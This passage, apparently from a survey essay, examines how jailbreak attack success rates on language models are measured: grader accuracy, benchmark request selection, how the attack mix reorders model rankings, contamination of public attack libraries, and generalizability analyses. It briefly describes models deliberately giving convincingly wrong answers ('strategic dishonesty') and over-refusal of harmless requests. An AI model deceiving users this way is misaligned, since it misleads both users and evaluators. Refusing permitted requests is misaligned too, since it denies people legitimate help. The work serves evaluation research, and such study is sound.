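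Mu ran six graders on two sets of labelled responses. JailbreakQR has 400 responses from four models, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o-mini and leaves out explicit refusals, which are easy to grade. Five of the six graders need a general-purpose model, and Mu ran all five on the same one, a version of Qwen modified not to refuse. JADES was the most accurate, at 92.3% on the first set and 95.2% on the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came next (89.5% and 93.0%), followed by the *HarmBench* classifier.

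Only 73 of the 330 responses in JailMeter-Eva are real successes, so a grader that never reported a success would be right 78% of the time. The accuracy figures for this dataset should be compared with that baseline. Huang and colleagues, who created the dataset, found one grader that never reported a success. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall figures they published. The true success rate, according to the human labels, is 22%.

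| Grader | Accuracy | Real successes found | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter, then Llama Guard | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 81% | 26% | 8% |
| JailMeter | 97% | 95% | 22% |
| *HarmBench* classifier | 80% | 85% | 35% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29% | 99% | 92% |

StrongREJECT and the *HarmBench* classifier have almost the same accuracy on this dataset but would give success rates of 8% and 35%. JailbreakRadar's rate is 92% partly because it counts partial and indirect answers as successes, while the people who labelled the dataset required a complete answer.

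StrongREJECT's accuracy on this dataset was 81% in the test by Huang and colleagues but 93% in Mu's. The main difference seems to be the model that applied the rubric, which was GPT-4o-mini in the first test and Qwen in the second. A stronger model doesn't always help, since StrongREJECT detected none of the real successes with GPT-5.1 as the grader. JailMeter's accuracy was 97% with GPT-4o-mini, 91% with GPT-4o and 79% with a small Qwen model. In Mu's test, it was not among the three best graders, even on the dataset its creators had built. A paper that names StrongREJECT as its grader but not the model that ran it omits a detail that can change the result a great deal.

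The second audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), concludes that graders perform only slightly better than a coin flip on average. It started with 100 *HarmBench* requests, four open-weight models and five ways of eliciting answers, including simply asking. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label another 4,272.

The researchers had people label only responses that a tuned version of the StrongREJECT grader had already marked as harmful, so the labelled responses were not a random sample. Labelling everything would have used up the budget on easy cases, because most attempts end in a refusal and one of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

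Human labellers judged 5,205 (78%) of the 6,642 responses that the StrongREJECT grader had flagged to be harmless and 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. The paper appears to have swapped the two percentages, but it also reports that the number of responses falls as the harm rating rises, which fits the counts.

This result can be consistent with the good results in Mu's audit, even if the two graders are equally accurate. (They are not identical, because Mu used the rubric version of StrongREJECT.) Suppose that only 1% of all responses are real successes, and that a grader correctly flags 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 3.3% of the failures. This is a fairly good grader, but only 22% of the responses it flags will be real successes, because failures are so much more common.

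The researchers next drew a set of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, and tested four other graders on it. The graders' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. The *HarmBench* classifier was 88% accurate on JailbreakQR in Mu's audit, but here it was only 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% accurate on those of a larger Gemma model.

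An imaginary set of 1,000 responses shows how one grader can do well in one audit and badly in another:

| Type of response | Number | Marked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 900 | 900 |
| Sounds compliant but contains nothing harmful | 60 | 15 |
| Real success | 40 | 36 |

This grader is right 951 times on the whole set, an accuracy of 95%. An audit of 40 real successes and 40 of the responses that only sound compliant would find it right about 46 times out of 80, or 57.5%. Both figures are correct for the responses they cover. Even with 95% accuracy on the whole set, the grader would report a success rate of 8.1% when the true rate is 4%, about double.

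Leaving out refusals can't be the whole explanation, since JailMeter-Eva also leaves them out and the best graders still do well on it. One grader had already misjudged every harmless response in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and graders tend to make the same mistakes. When the other three graders were all wrong about a response, one grader's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% and another's from 54% to 17%. The two audits also differ in their models, attacks and labelling rules, and JADES, the best grader in Mu's audit, was not among the four graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

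Mu's figures are probably the better guide for a tester who draws one response per request and reports an average, at least for the JailbreakQR set, which includes refusals. The second audit better matches an attack that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever the grader flags as successful. In one of its comparisons, Best-of-N fell from the highest success rate to the lowest once the researchers allowed for false positives.

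The adjustment multiplies the measured success rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are real successes. For single responses, the result equals $\text{TPR}\times a$, so it removes false positives but still omits real successes that the grader missed. It can also understate any-of-K rates. If the grader flagged ten responses to the same request, the chance that at least one is real is usually higher than the chance that any particular one is. The paper notes this and advises testers to collect several flagged responses per request rather than stopping at the first.

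Using several graders does not solve the problem either. In the second audit, the graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong on several requests. In the scanner study by Erez and colleagues, a majority vote of three language models agreed with the reference 88.1% of the time, slightly less than the best of the three alone (89.3%).

Testers could instead keep only requests whose answers are easy to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a set of 41 such requests, which raises the graders' average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain is probably luck, since the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. The smaller set also covers a narrower range of harms, so its success rate estimates something different from the full test's.

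### Answers that are wrong on purpose

A model can also give an answer that sounds harmful but is deliberately wrong. For example, a user who asks for a dangerous recipe might get confident, detailed instructions that could never work. Panfilov and colleagues called this behaviour strategic dishonesty in 2025. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that they found such answers fool the classifiers that testers use to detect harmful output.

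The StrongREJECT rubric offers little protection against convincing but incorrect answers, because it rates how specific and convincing an answer is, not whether it is correct. Human labels may not help either. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* were told to judge whether the model complied, not whether its information was correct, so they would mark a convincing fake as harmful. If a grader did the same, the audit would count its judgment as correct and underestimate its false positive rate.

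How to count these deliberately wrong answers depends on the threat model. A developer concerned with damage should count them as failed attacks, because the attacker gains nothing from instructions that don't work. They are also failed attacks under the criterion of Mazeika and colleagues, which requires a clear attempt to comply, but a grader that sees only the text can't distinguish a deliberate error from an accidental one. If some models give such answers much more often than others, their attack success rates will be inflated more, and they will look less safe than they are.

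Checking the facts in a response would settle many cases. Souly and colleagues chose questions that have verifiable answers and that a person with internet access could answer in about an hour, so a tester could compare a model's response with a correct one. For biological or chemical weapons, this check would require experts and involve writing down the information that the developer wants to keep from spreading.

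### Disagreement between human labellers

People who grade the same responses under the same instructions agree fairly well. Three labellers of 100 JailMeter-Eva responses had an agreement score of 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A similar measure gave 0.82 for JailbreakQR. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its team reviewed 90 labels from hired workers and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

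That level of agreement is good enough to identify a bad grader, but it makes very low success rates hard to measure. If two people make independent mistakes at the same rate and agree 95% of the time, each is wrong about 2.6% of the time. For a model with a true success rate of 2%, one person's false positives would outnumber the real successes. A majority vote of three people would cut the error rate to about 0.2% if their mistakes were independent, but ambiguous responses are likely to mislead all three.

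Different labelling instructions can change the labels much more. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a response with partial information and heavy caveats as harmful. Mu also counts partial successes in JailbreakQR as successes. In JailMeter-Eva, an incomplete answer counts as a failure. Malware that doesn't run can count as harmful in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, while labellers who look for useful help might not count it as harmful. So the same grades can be accurate by one team's labels and inaccurate by another's.

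Chouldechova and colleagues urge caution about all published accuracy figures because few studies state precisely what they count as a success. The problem is worst for harms with disputed definitions, such as stereotyping and hate speech. Two careful labellers may disagree about these because they have different views of what is harmful, and adding more labellers would measure that disagreement more precisely without resolving it.

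## Benchmark comparisons: which requests and attacks are in the test

Even with a perfect grader, a benchmark's score would depend on which harmful goals and attacks it includes. The score reflects how often attackers in general succeed only if those goals and attacks resemble theirs.

### Which harmful goals the requests represent

For their comparison of 17 jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories based on AI companies' usage policies. Without any attack, the success rate ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and in some categories it was 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to find out why, and found that many were harmless. One request in the adult-content category is for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political category, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the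 ten requests, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Chu's team had singled out this category because jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. Many of those successes may be answers that OpenAI would have allowed.

Harmless requests in a benchmark can also change which model looks safer. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are harmless. A model that answers only those 30 has an attack success rate of 30%. A second model that answers 15 of the harmless requests and 7 of the harmful ones has a rate of 22%, so it looks safer even though it is the only one that answered harmful requests.

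Near-copies of a request also distort the score, because they give one goal extra weight. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured the similarity between requests in two widely used sets. At a strict threshold, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-identical to others in the set. HarmBench had fewer near-copies, but at a looser threshold 16% of its requests had one, compared with 3.5% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Duplicates also make a test less precise than it looks. If 520 requests amount to only 300 distinct ones, the standard error is about 30% larger than the usual formula gives. Golchin and Wetter, who work for a data-labelling company, also object that the requests are unrealistically blunt, with phrases such as "without getting caught" that few real attackers would use.

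Some requests ask for information that is easy to find, so it matters little if a model answers them. One of the HarmBench researchers spent ten minutes on Google looking for an answer to each of 20 AdvBench requests and found answers to half. The same researcher found no answers to 20 of HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with supporting material, such as a profile of the person the attacker wants to deceive. Mazeika and colleagues report that attacks succeeded considerably more often on these contextual requests than on the others. A test made up of short, searchable requests may therefore understate how often attacks succeed when a model's help would make the most difference.

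*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic way to choose requests. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, already had about 12,000 public test prompts. The team sent them to 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. It ranked these by how many models had responded safely and took the top 75 for each of 11 types of hazard. Two reviewers then picked 24 per hazard, preferring short and direct requests.

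This procedure selects requests that most models refuse but some do not, which makes sense for measuring how much an attack raises the success rate. It also leaves out every request that all the models refused. The final 264 requests are not a random sample, as the team acknowledges for each hazard, so the 11.1% success rate without attacks is a poor guide to how often models answer harmful requests in general.

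### How the mix of attacks can decide the ranking

Choosing a representative set of attacks is harder still, because no list of all possible attacks exists to sample from. Suppose Model A fails 10% of the time against one family of attacks and 50% of the time against another, while Model B fails 30% and 20% of the time. The overall score depends on how the library divides its prompts between the two families:

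| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Library split 80/20 | Library split 60/40 | Library split 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 50% | 18% | 26% | 42% |
| Model B | 30% | 20% | 28% | 26% | 22% |

Model A looks safer if family 1 makes up more than 60% of the library, and Model B looks safer if it makes up less. The order can reverse without either library being wrong, because each model has the lower attack success rate against one of the families. If one model had the lower rate against both, it would have the lower overall rate with any mix of the two.

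An average success rate describes attackers who use the library's methods in roughly the library's proportions. Even a developer who knows which methods attackers currently use can't rely on that knowledge for long, because attackers switch to whatever works. Once attackers learn that family 2 works on Model A, most of them will use it against that model.

For an informed attacker, the highest family rate is more relevant, and by that measure Model B is safer, at 30% compared with 50% for Model A. An attacker who tries both families on every request would succeed on 50% to 60% of requests with Model A and 30% to 50% with Model B, depending on how many requests both families succeed on. But a maximum, like the worst result from several wordings, means little unless the tester also reports which attacks were in the library and how many prompts each one had.

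Reporting each family separately lets readers apply their own weights, but it makes each rate less precise. If a tester divides 400 attempts among 20 families, each rate rests on 20 attempts and can have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Maple and colleagues at MLCommons published rates for each category of attack only as averages over all eight models they tested, because they couldn't yet give adequate margins of error for individual models.

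The averages they did publish show how much the mix matters. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format 32.8%, while encoding tricks, direct overrides and small changes to the text all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. The overall rate was 18.7%. A library with only the two strongest categories would have given about 34% for the same models, and one with only the weaker ones would have given about 13%. (The grader was unreliable on difficult responses, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

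The team also warns against comparing version 1.0 with version 0.5. The models, requests, attacks and grader all changed between the two releases. Attacks raised the unsafe-response rate by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and by 7.6 points in version 1.0, but the smaller rise does not necessarily mean that models became safer. Among the three smallest models in version 1.0, the average rise was about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 figure.

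### Tests that cross many attacks with many models

HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) was an early attempt to deal with this by testing 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. Robustness differed greatly between model families but did not vary consistently with size within a family.

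They also trained a model to resist GCG, the automated search attack described earlier. GCG succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. But both Llama 2 models were more robust on average across a larger set of attacks, because the training helped less against attacks unlike GCG. A benchmark that used only GCG would have ranked the new model first by a wide margin.

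Two later benchmarks, both cited in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), likewise found no defence that was best against every attack. The first, from 2025, covered 19 attacks and nine defences, and the second, from 2026, covered nine of each.

The fullest recent results come from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys they examined, 20 judged attacks by success rate alone. Their own benchmark ran 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025, using 200 HarmBench requests. They then repeated the attacks on nine of the models with new requests chosen to overlap as little as possible with HarmBench. The last column of this table shows the average of their published rates for the new requests.

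| | Average of 13 attacks, HarmBench | Highest single attack, HarmBench | Average of 13 attacks, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 16.8% | 68.5% | 26.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 79.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% | 64.0% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1% | 73.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.2% | 95.0% | 46.3% |

OpenAI's o1-mini has the lowest average attack success rate of the ten models tested on HarmBench, but Gemini has the lowest maximum. Claude ranks second by average and fourth by maximum. The difference between Gemini's maximum and o1-mini's could be due to chance, but the difference between Gemini's and Claude's is too large for that. Gemini and o1-mini differ far more on individual attacks. GPTFuzzer succeeded 64% of the time on Gemini and 9% on o1-mini, while ReNeLLM succeeded 27% of the time on Gemini and 68.5% on o1-mini. Real models can therefore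 behave like the imaginary models A and B.

Average success rates also depend on how testers group attacks. Xu and colleagues sort 13 attacks into seven types, with four attacks in one type and only one in some others. The average success rates against Claude and Gemini are nearly equal (23.2% and 23.6%) if each attack has the same weight, but differ more (19.6% and 25.0%) if each type does.

Each of the 13 attacks succeeded less often against o1-mini than against GPT-3.5 Turbo and four other models in the study, so o1-mini ranks as more robust than those five however the attacks are weighted. We would expect this if robustness were a fixed trait, but it holds only where the models differ widely in robustness. Among the most robust models, the order depends on the choice of attacks.

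Changing the requests also affected the order at the top. On the new requests, Claude's average was lower than o1-mini's, but that gap could be due to chance, because the published rates suggest there were only about 50 new requests. A few other differences were far too large to be due to chance. One attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-Max rose from 0% to 74%, and GPTFuzzer's success rate on DeepSeek-V3 fell from 88.5% to 12%. New requests alone seem unlikely to explain such large differences. The paper's tables also give conflicting figures for some combinations of model and attack, so errors or undocumented changes in the set-up may have contributed.

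### How a public library ages

A library of attacks can lose its value as models improve. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, includes an older fixed attack that succeeds only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. Any defence tested on that model with that attack will show a success rate close to zero, a result *AutoDojo* calls "cheaply earned", so the test can no longer distinguish a good defence from a useless one.

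The library ages in a more troublesome way when developers train on it, either deliberately or because it is in text collected from the web. The model may learn to refuse those particular requests or recognise those particular attacks without becoming equally resistant to others. HarmBench's rules forbid tuning on its 410 test requests and set aside another 100 for development, but the requests are public and nobody can check whether a company has followed the rules.

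Xu and colleagues tried to measure this effect by training two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, directly on HarmBench. They report that the average attack success rate fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench and 26.1 points on the new requests, which would mean that nearly all of the benefit carried over. But all 13 of the new-request figures for the trained Qwen model are identical to the HarmBench figures for the trained Mistral model, which looks like a copying error. For Mistral alone, the published rates give a fall of about 35 points on HarmBench and 18 points on the new requests. Training on HarmBench therefore made Mistral safer in general, but only by about half as much as its HarmBench results suggest.

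They argue that exposure to HarmBench can't fully explain why newer models do better, since even after this training the two older models were less robust than o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is probably right for the latter two, which also did well on the new requests. The evidence is weaker for the newer models as a group, because the average attack success rate against them was 15 points lower than against the older models on HarmBench but only six points lower on the new requests. The comparison is also less clear because two of the four "older" models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, came out after HarmBench.

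One remedy is to keep the test secret. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored 26 AI benchmarks on how well their design protects them from ageing, and 24 scored 28 or less out of 100. The other two, which scored 75 and 52, both keep their test material private. These scores are expert judgements about documented precautions, not measurements of how fast each benchmark aged, and some members of the team helped build the top scorer, MLCommons's AILuminate. Their reasoning is still persuasive. For example, if a benchmark's grader is public, a developer can build it into the product, block every response it flags, and get a perfect score.

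The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark does not publish its attack prompts, the names of its attacks or the details of its grader, and some current public trackers also withhold test items. This makes the results harder to check. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of Chu's requests were harmless, but they could check only because Chu's team had published them. With a private test, outsiders must trust the tester to have noticed such problems. As a compromise, Maple and colleagues keep full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. A member organisation has reviewed how they implemented the attacks.

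Keeping prompts secret also limits which models a tester can include, because sending a prompt to a company's server reveals it to the company. Partly for this reason, the MLCommons team tested only open-weight models, whose data handling it could control. As a result, the benchmark currently leaves out most of the leading commercial systems.

*JailbreakBench*, a 2024 benchmark, took the opposite approach and published the prompts that its attacks produced. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on the project, argues that most attack code is already public, that developers can use published jailbreaks to train safer models, and that well-understood threats are easier to defend against than secret ones. This is a good argument for publishing attacks, but training on the published prompts makes them less useful as a test. *Jailbreak Distillation*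 (2025) proposes a compromise in which testers regularly generate new sets of prompts from existing attacks. That should help with contamination, but each set is a new sample, so a 12% success rate from one year may not be comparable with 12% from the next.

### What a fixed library can still measure

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) both found that attackers who adapt to a particular defence do far better than fixed lists of attacks. A low attack success rate on a fixed list is therefore best read as a sign that a system has met a minimum requirement. The research organisation FAR.AI takes roughly this view in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), where it describes its standard as a minimal level of resilience against static attacks. It tested only a sample of the combinations of known techniques,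 because there were too many to run on even four models, and it left out attacks that adapt to the target.

Fixed libraries are better suited to comparing versions of the same model. Software developers call this regression testing. They rerun old tests after every change to check that nothing has broken. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns published attacks into programs that run in a common framework, partly to allow consistent comparison over time. The library doesn't have to represent all attackers for this purpose, because the developer only wants to know whether the new version behaves differently on the same prompts.

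Reusing the prompts also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose 48 of 400 prompts succeed against the old version (12%) and 36 against the new one (9%). If the developer had used two separate random sets of 400 prompts, the three-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose the developer used the same 400 prompts for both versions, and 20 stopped working while eight started working. The difference is still three points, but its standard error is only about 1.3 points, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement on these prompts.

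Whether the improvement extends to other prompts depends on how the developer achieved it. If the developer trained the new version on the 400 prompts or close variants of them, the fall in the success rate may mostly reflect familiarity with those prompts. But if attacks that the old version resisted start to work on the new one, in greater numbers than chance would produce, the model has become weaker in at least one respect, even if the library is old or unrepresentative.

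## Statistical studies across models: is there one underlying trait?

A fixed list of attacks can be enough for a developer comparing two versions of one model. Ranking models from different companies is harder, because the ranking is useful only if it holds under different attacks. In Xu and colleagues' results, o1-mini looked safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo under every attack, but whether it looked safer than Gemini 2.0 Flash depended on the attack.

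If success rates reflect a fixed trait, models should rank in roughly the same order whichever attack a tester uses. Alternatively, the gap between two models may depend on the attack, which statisticians call a model-by-attack interaction. If the interaction is strong, a model's resistance to role play is a poor predictor of its resistance to an encoding trick.

*Jailbreak Foundry* ran 30 attacks on ten models with a single grader and describes robustness as "highly attack-dependent". Recent models that resisted most attacks were still severely vulnerable to a few. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was vulnerable to every attack, with an average success rate of 78.8% and a minimum of 50%. Park and colleagues found that the effect of a system prompt also depended on the combination of model and attack.

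An interaction can also change the size of a gap between models without reversing it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three recent models with, among other attacks, a one-shot persuasion attack and a search that refines its prompts. Persuasion succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. With both attacks pooled, the rates were 2.72%, 5.76% and 8.19%. The models rank in the same order, but the rate for Fable 5.1 is 18 times that for Fable 5 with persuasion alone and three times with the attacks pooled.

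The most direct statistic would be the correlation, across models, between success rates under one attack and under another. Published studies rarely, if ever, report it. It would also be imprecise with so few models. With ten, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.86.

### How much interaction is too much?

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests with several sources of error, estimates the degree to which a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to others that the tester would find equally acceptable. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) explains the method for language models that rate short messages written by learners of English. The method transfers easily to jailbreak tests.

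Suppose every model faces every attack, and several graders mark all the responses. The differences between the resulting success rates then have several sources, each with its own variance:

| Part | Symbol | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Model | $\sigma^2_m$ | Differences between models that persist across attacks and graders |
| Model-by-attack | $\sigma^2_{ma}$ | Gaps between models that change with the attack |
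| Model-by-grader | $\sigma^2_{mg}$ | Gaps between models that change with the grader |
| Residual | $\sigma^2_e$ | Random variation between runs, and anything more complicated |

Attacks also differ in strength and graders in strictness, but these differences drop out of a ranking if they affect all models equally. With $n_a$ attacks and $n_g$ graders, the generalizability coefficient is

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{ma}}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{mg}}{n_g}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_a n_g}}$$

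The ratio runs from 0 to 1. Its numerator is the part of the variation that a single trait could explain, and the extra terms in its denominator are errors that shrink as the tester averages over more attacks and graders.

As an example, let the model variance be 0.010, so that models' long-run success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Let the model-by-attack variance be 0.020, and ignore the other terms. With three attacks,

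$$G=\frac{0.010}{0.010+0.020/3}=0.60$$

and with ten attacks it is $0.010/0.012=0.83$. These figures are also the correlations to expect between two teams that each draw their own three or ten attacks at random from the same large pool. If the scores follow a normal distribution, they also determine how often the two teams would put a random pair of models in the same order:

| Attacks per team | $G$ | Pairs in the same order | $G$ with one grader and $\sigma^2_{mg}=0.002$ |
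|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 61% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 70% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 89% | 0.79 |

A coefficient of 0.60 means that the teams would disagree on the order of three in ten pairs of models. The last column adds a small model-by-grader term. Running more attacks does not reduce this term, so a team with one grader could never get a coefficient above 0.83. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that jailbreak studies rarely report graders' error rates separately for each model, and these rates are needed to estimate the term. The evidence on its size is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found no reversal in the overall order of their three models when they changed the grader, whereas *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that the ranking of its seven models depended on the measure of success.

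The coefficient depends on the group of models tested as well as on the test. If the models were more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 10, the same ten attacks would give a coefficient of only 0.56. A test can therefore separate old models from new ones reliably but rank the leading few poorly, and those are the ones that buyers and regulators most want to compare.

The coefficient also depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. The calculation treats the attacks as a random sample from a larger pool, but ten variants of one template are not ten independent draws. If a developer cares only about the three attacks in the library, the model-by-attack differences are part of what the test should measure, not error, and the coefficient in the simplified example would be 1. This value quantifies the more cautious reading of a success rate, as a disposition under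 stated conditions. Kishore makes the same distinction for graders and warns that the higher coefficient supports only the narrower claim.

Close agreement between reruns can hide variation across prompts and grading models. In Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated data, repeated runs of one grading set-up agree at about 0.93, but the coefficient for generalising to other prompts and grading models is 0.74.

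### The missing decomposition

No published study appears to have done this full decomposition on jailbreak scores, so nobody knows whether the example's numbers are realistic. Several studies have estimated parts of it or done a similar analysis on other data.

In the closest study, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that, for example, splits a task among several copies of the model). From about 60,000 graded responses, Gringras estimated a coefficient of 0.25 for a combined safety score. The model-by-benchmark interaction made up 58.8% of the random variance. Tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the set-ups to eight was projected to raise the coefficient only to 0.51.

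However, these benchmarks cover social bias, flattery, truthfulness and needless refusals, and there is little reason to expect one trait behind all four. Jailbreak attacks have more in common, so their coefficient could well be higher. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, because even with no other source of error, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from that many runs from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate.

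In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models grade 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Terms involving the grader accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing pooled the responses from the four tested models, so the result shows that graders differ in strictness but not whether they rank the models differently.

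Two other studies measured how much success depends on the request. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the choice of harmful behaviour explained 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which used human attackers, found a variance of 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between people (on a log-odds scale), after allowing for the model and the type of attack. When every model faces the same requests, these differences affect the ranking of models only if different requests favour different models. Neither study estimated that interaction.

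A study that could settle the question might test 20 models with 20 attacks from five families and 50 requests, applying every attack to every request on every model. Collecting three responses for each combination would produce 60,000 responses. Three graders would mark them all, and people would label a sample from each model and attack family to check the graders. For attacks that search for a prompt, the tester would give every model the same budget and repeat the search with several seeds. Repeating part of the test a month later would measure how much the results vary over time.

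The analysis would then estimate how much each part contributes, including the interactions of models with requests and with attack families, and report a margin of error for each. With 20 models, the interval for a variance would narrow to between 0.6 and 2.1 times the estimate. The tester should also repeat the analysis on the leading models alone, since a few very weak models could produce a high coefficient by themselves. *Jailbreak Foundry* already has results for every combination of its 30 attacks and ten models, which would be enough for a first estimate of the model-by-attack term without new experiments.

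### Fitting one number to each model

Item response theory, the source of the exam-question formula introduced earlier, uses results from individual prompts instead of averages. These results form a grid with a row for each model, a column for each prompt, and a success or failure in each cell. Software fits one robustness number for each model, and a difficulty and a sharpness for each prompt, to reproduce the grid as closely as possible.

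A single robustness score per model fits the data well if prompts that break the most robust models also break nearly all the others, but badly if generally robust models often fail on prompts that weaker models resist. If those failures cluster in one type of attack, such as encoding attacks, fitting the data requires a second score for resistance to that type.

Random variation in responses can make a single-trait explanation appear to fit poorly even when it is correct. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) simulated models that differed in only one trait. The main statistical component captured 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten.

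In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula separately to six safety benchmarks. The resulting rankings of models almost perfectly matched the rankings by ordinary score, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. This close match does not establish a single underlying trait, because both rankings come from the same responses and would nearly agree even if several traits were involved. They did not look for a common ability across the six benchmarks because the benchmarks target different kinds of harm.

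In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated each model's ability on each of eight benchmarks. They then used factor analysis on 134 models to find how few underlying dimensions could reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. One dimension explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Three dimensions, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

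This is less damaging to the single-trait view of jailbreaks than it sounds, because the suite also tests truthfulness and needless refusals. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. AdvBench, another list of harmful requests, fell under a separate "contextual harm" dimension with a health benchmark. But AdvBench and the health benchmark were also the only two of the eight graded by text matching, so that dimension may partly reflect the grading method.

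Models with high scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also tended to refuse more harmless requests, which is harder to reconcile with a robustness trait. Their scores on these tests had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on the benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests. The common factor in these tests may therefore be a general readiness to refuse. A tester could check this by separating discrimination from willingness to answer, as Gupta and Tanwisuth did in the work described earlier.

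Zhang and colleagues found much stronger support for a single dimension when they tested models on harmful prompts in ten languages. They collected 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. The first statistical dimension was 7.4 times as large as the second, well above their threshold of 3. On a second dataset the ratio was only 3.3, which they call borderline.

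These results also call for caution. The 61 configurations come from 16 base models at different sampling settings, and near-copies of one model will naturally agree. The effect of language also varied by model. Grok models answered harmful prompts 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The experiment varied the language and the type of harm but not the method of attack. A model that refuses questions about both weapons and fraud may still be vulnerable to role play.

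### Predicting a model's score from its neighbours

If models share enough structure, a tester should be able to estimate a new model's success rate without running the full test. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried this with 79 models from a collection spanning 24 providers.

The researchers sent the same prompts to every model and used separate software to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two models are close together if their responses are similar. The researchers used these distances to build an eight-dimensional map of the models, then predicted a new model's success rate from its position and the known rates of other models. They repeated the experiment 200 times, each time using 50 models to build the predictor and the other 29 to test it. The full test had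 2,622 prompts.

With 50 prompts per new model, about 98% fewer than the full 2,622, the combined method scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score about 0.25. This score comes mostly from the 50 prompts themselves. The method averages the success rate on those prompts with the map's prediction, and it gave the success rate 84% of the weight. The map alone scored 0.87. The headline result therefore mainly shows that the 2,622 prompts are redundant and that a small random sample represents them well.

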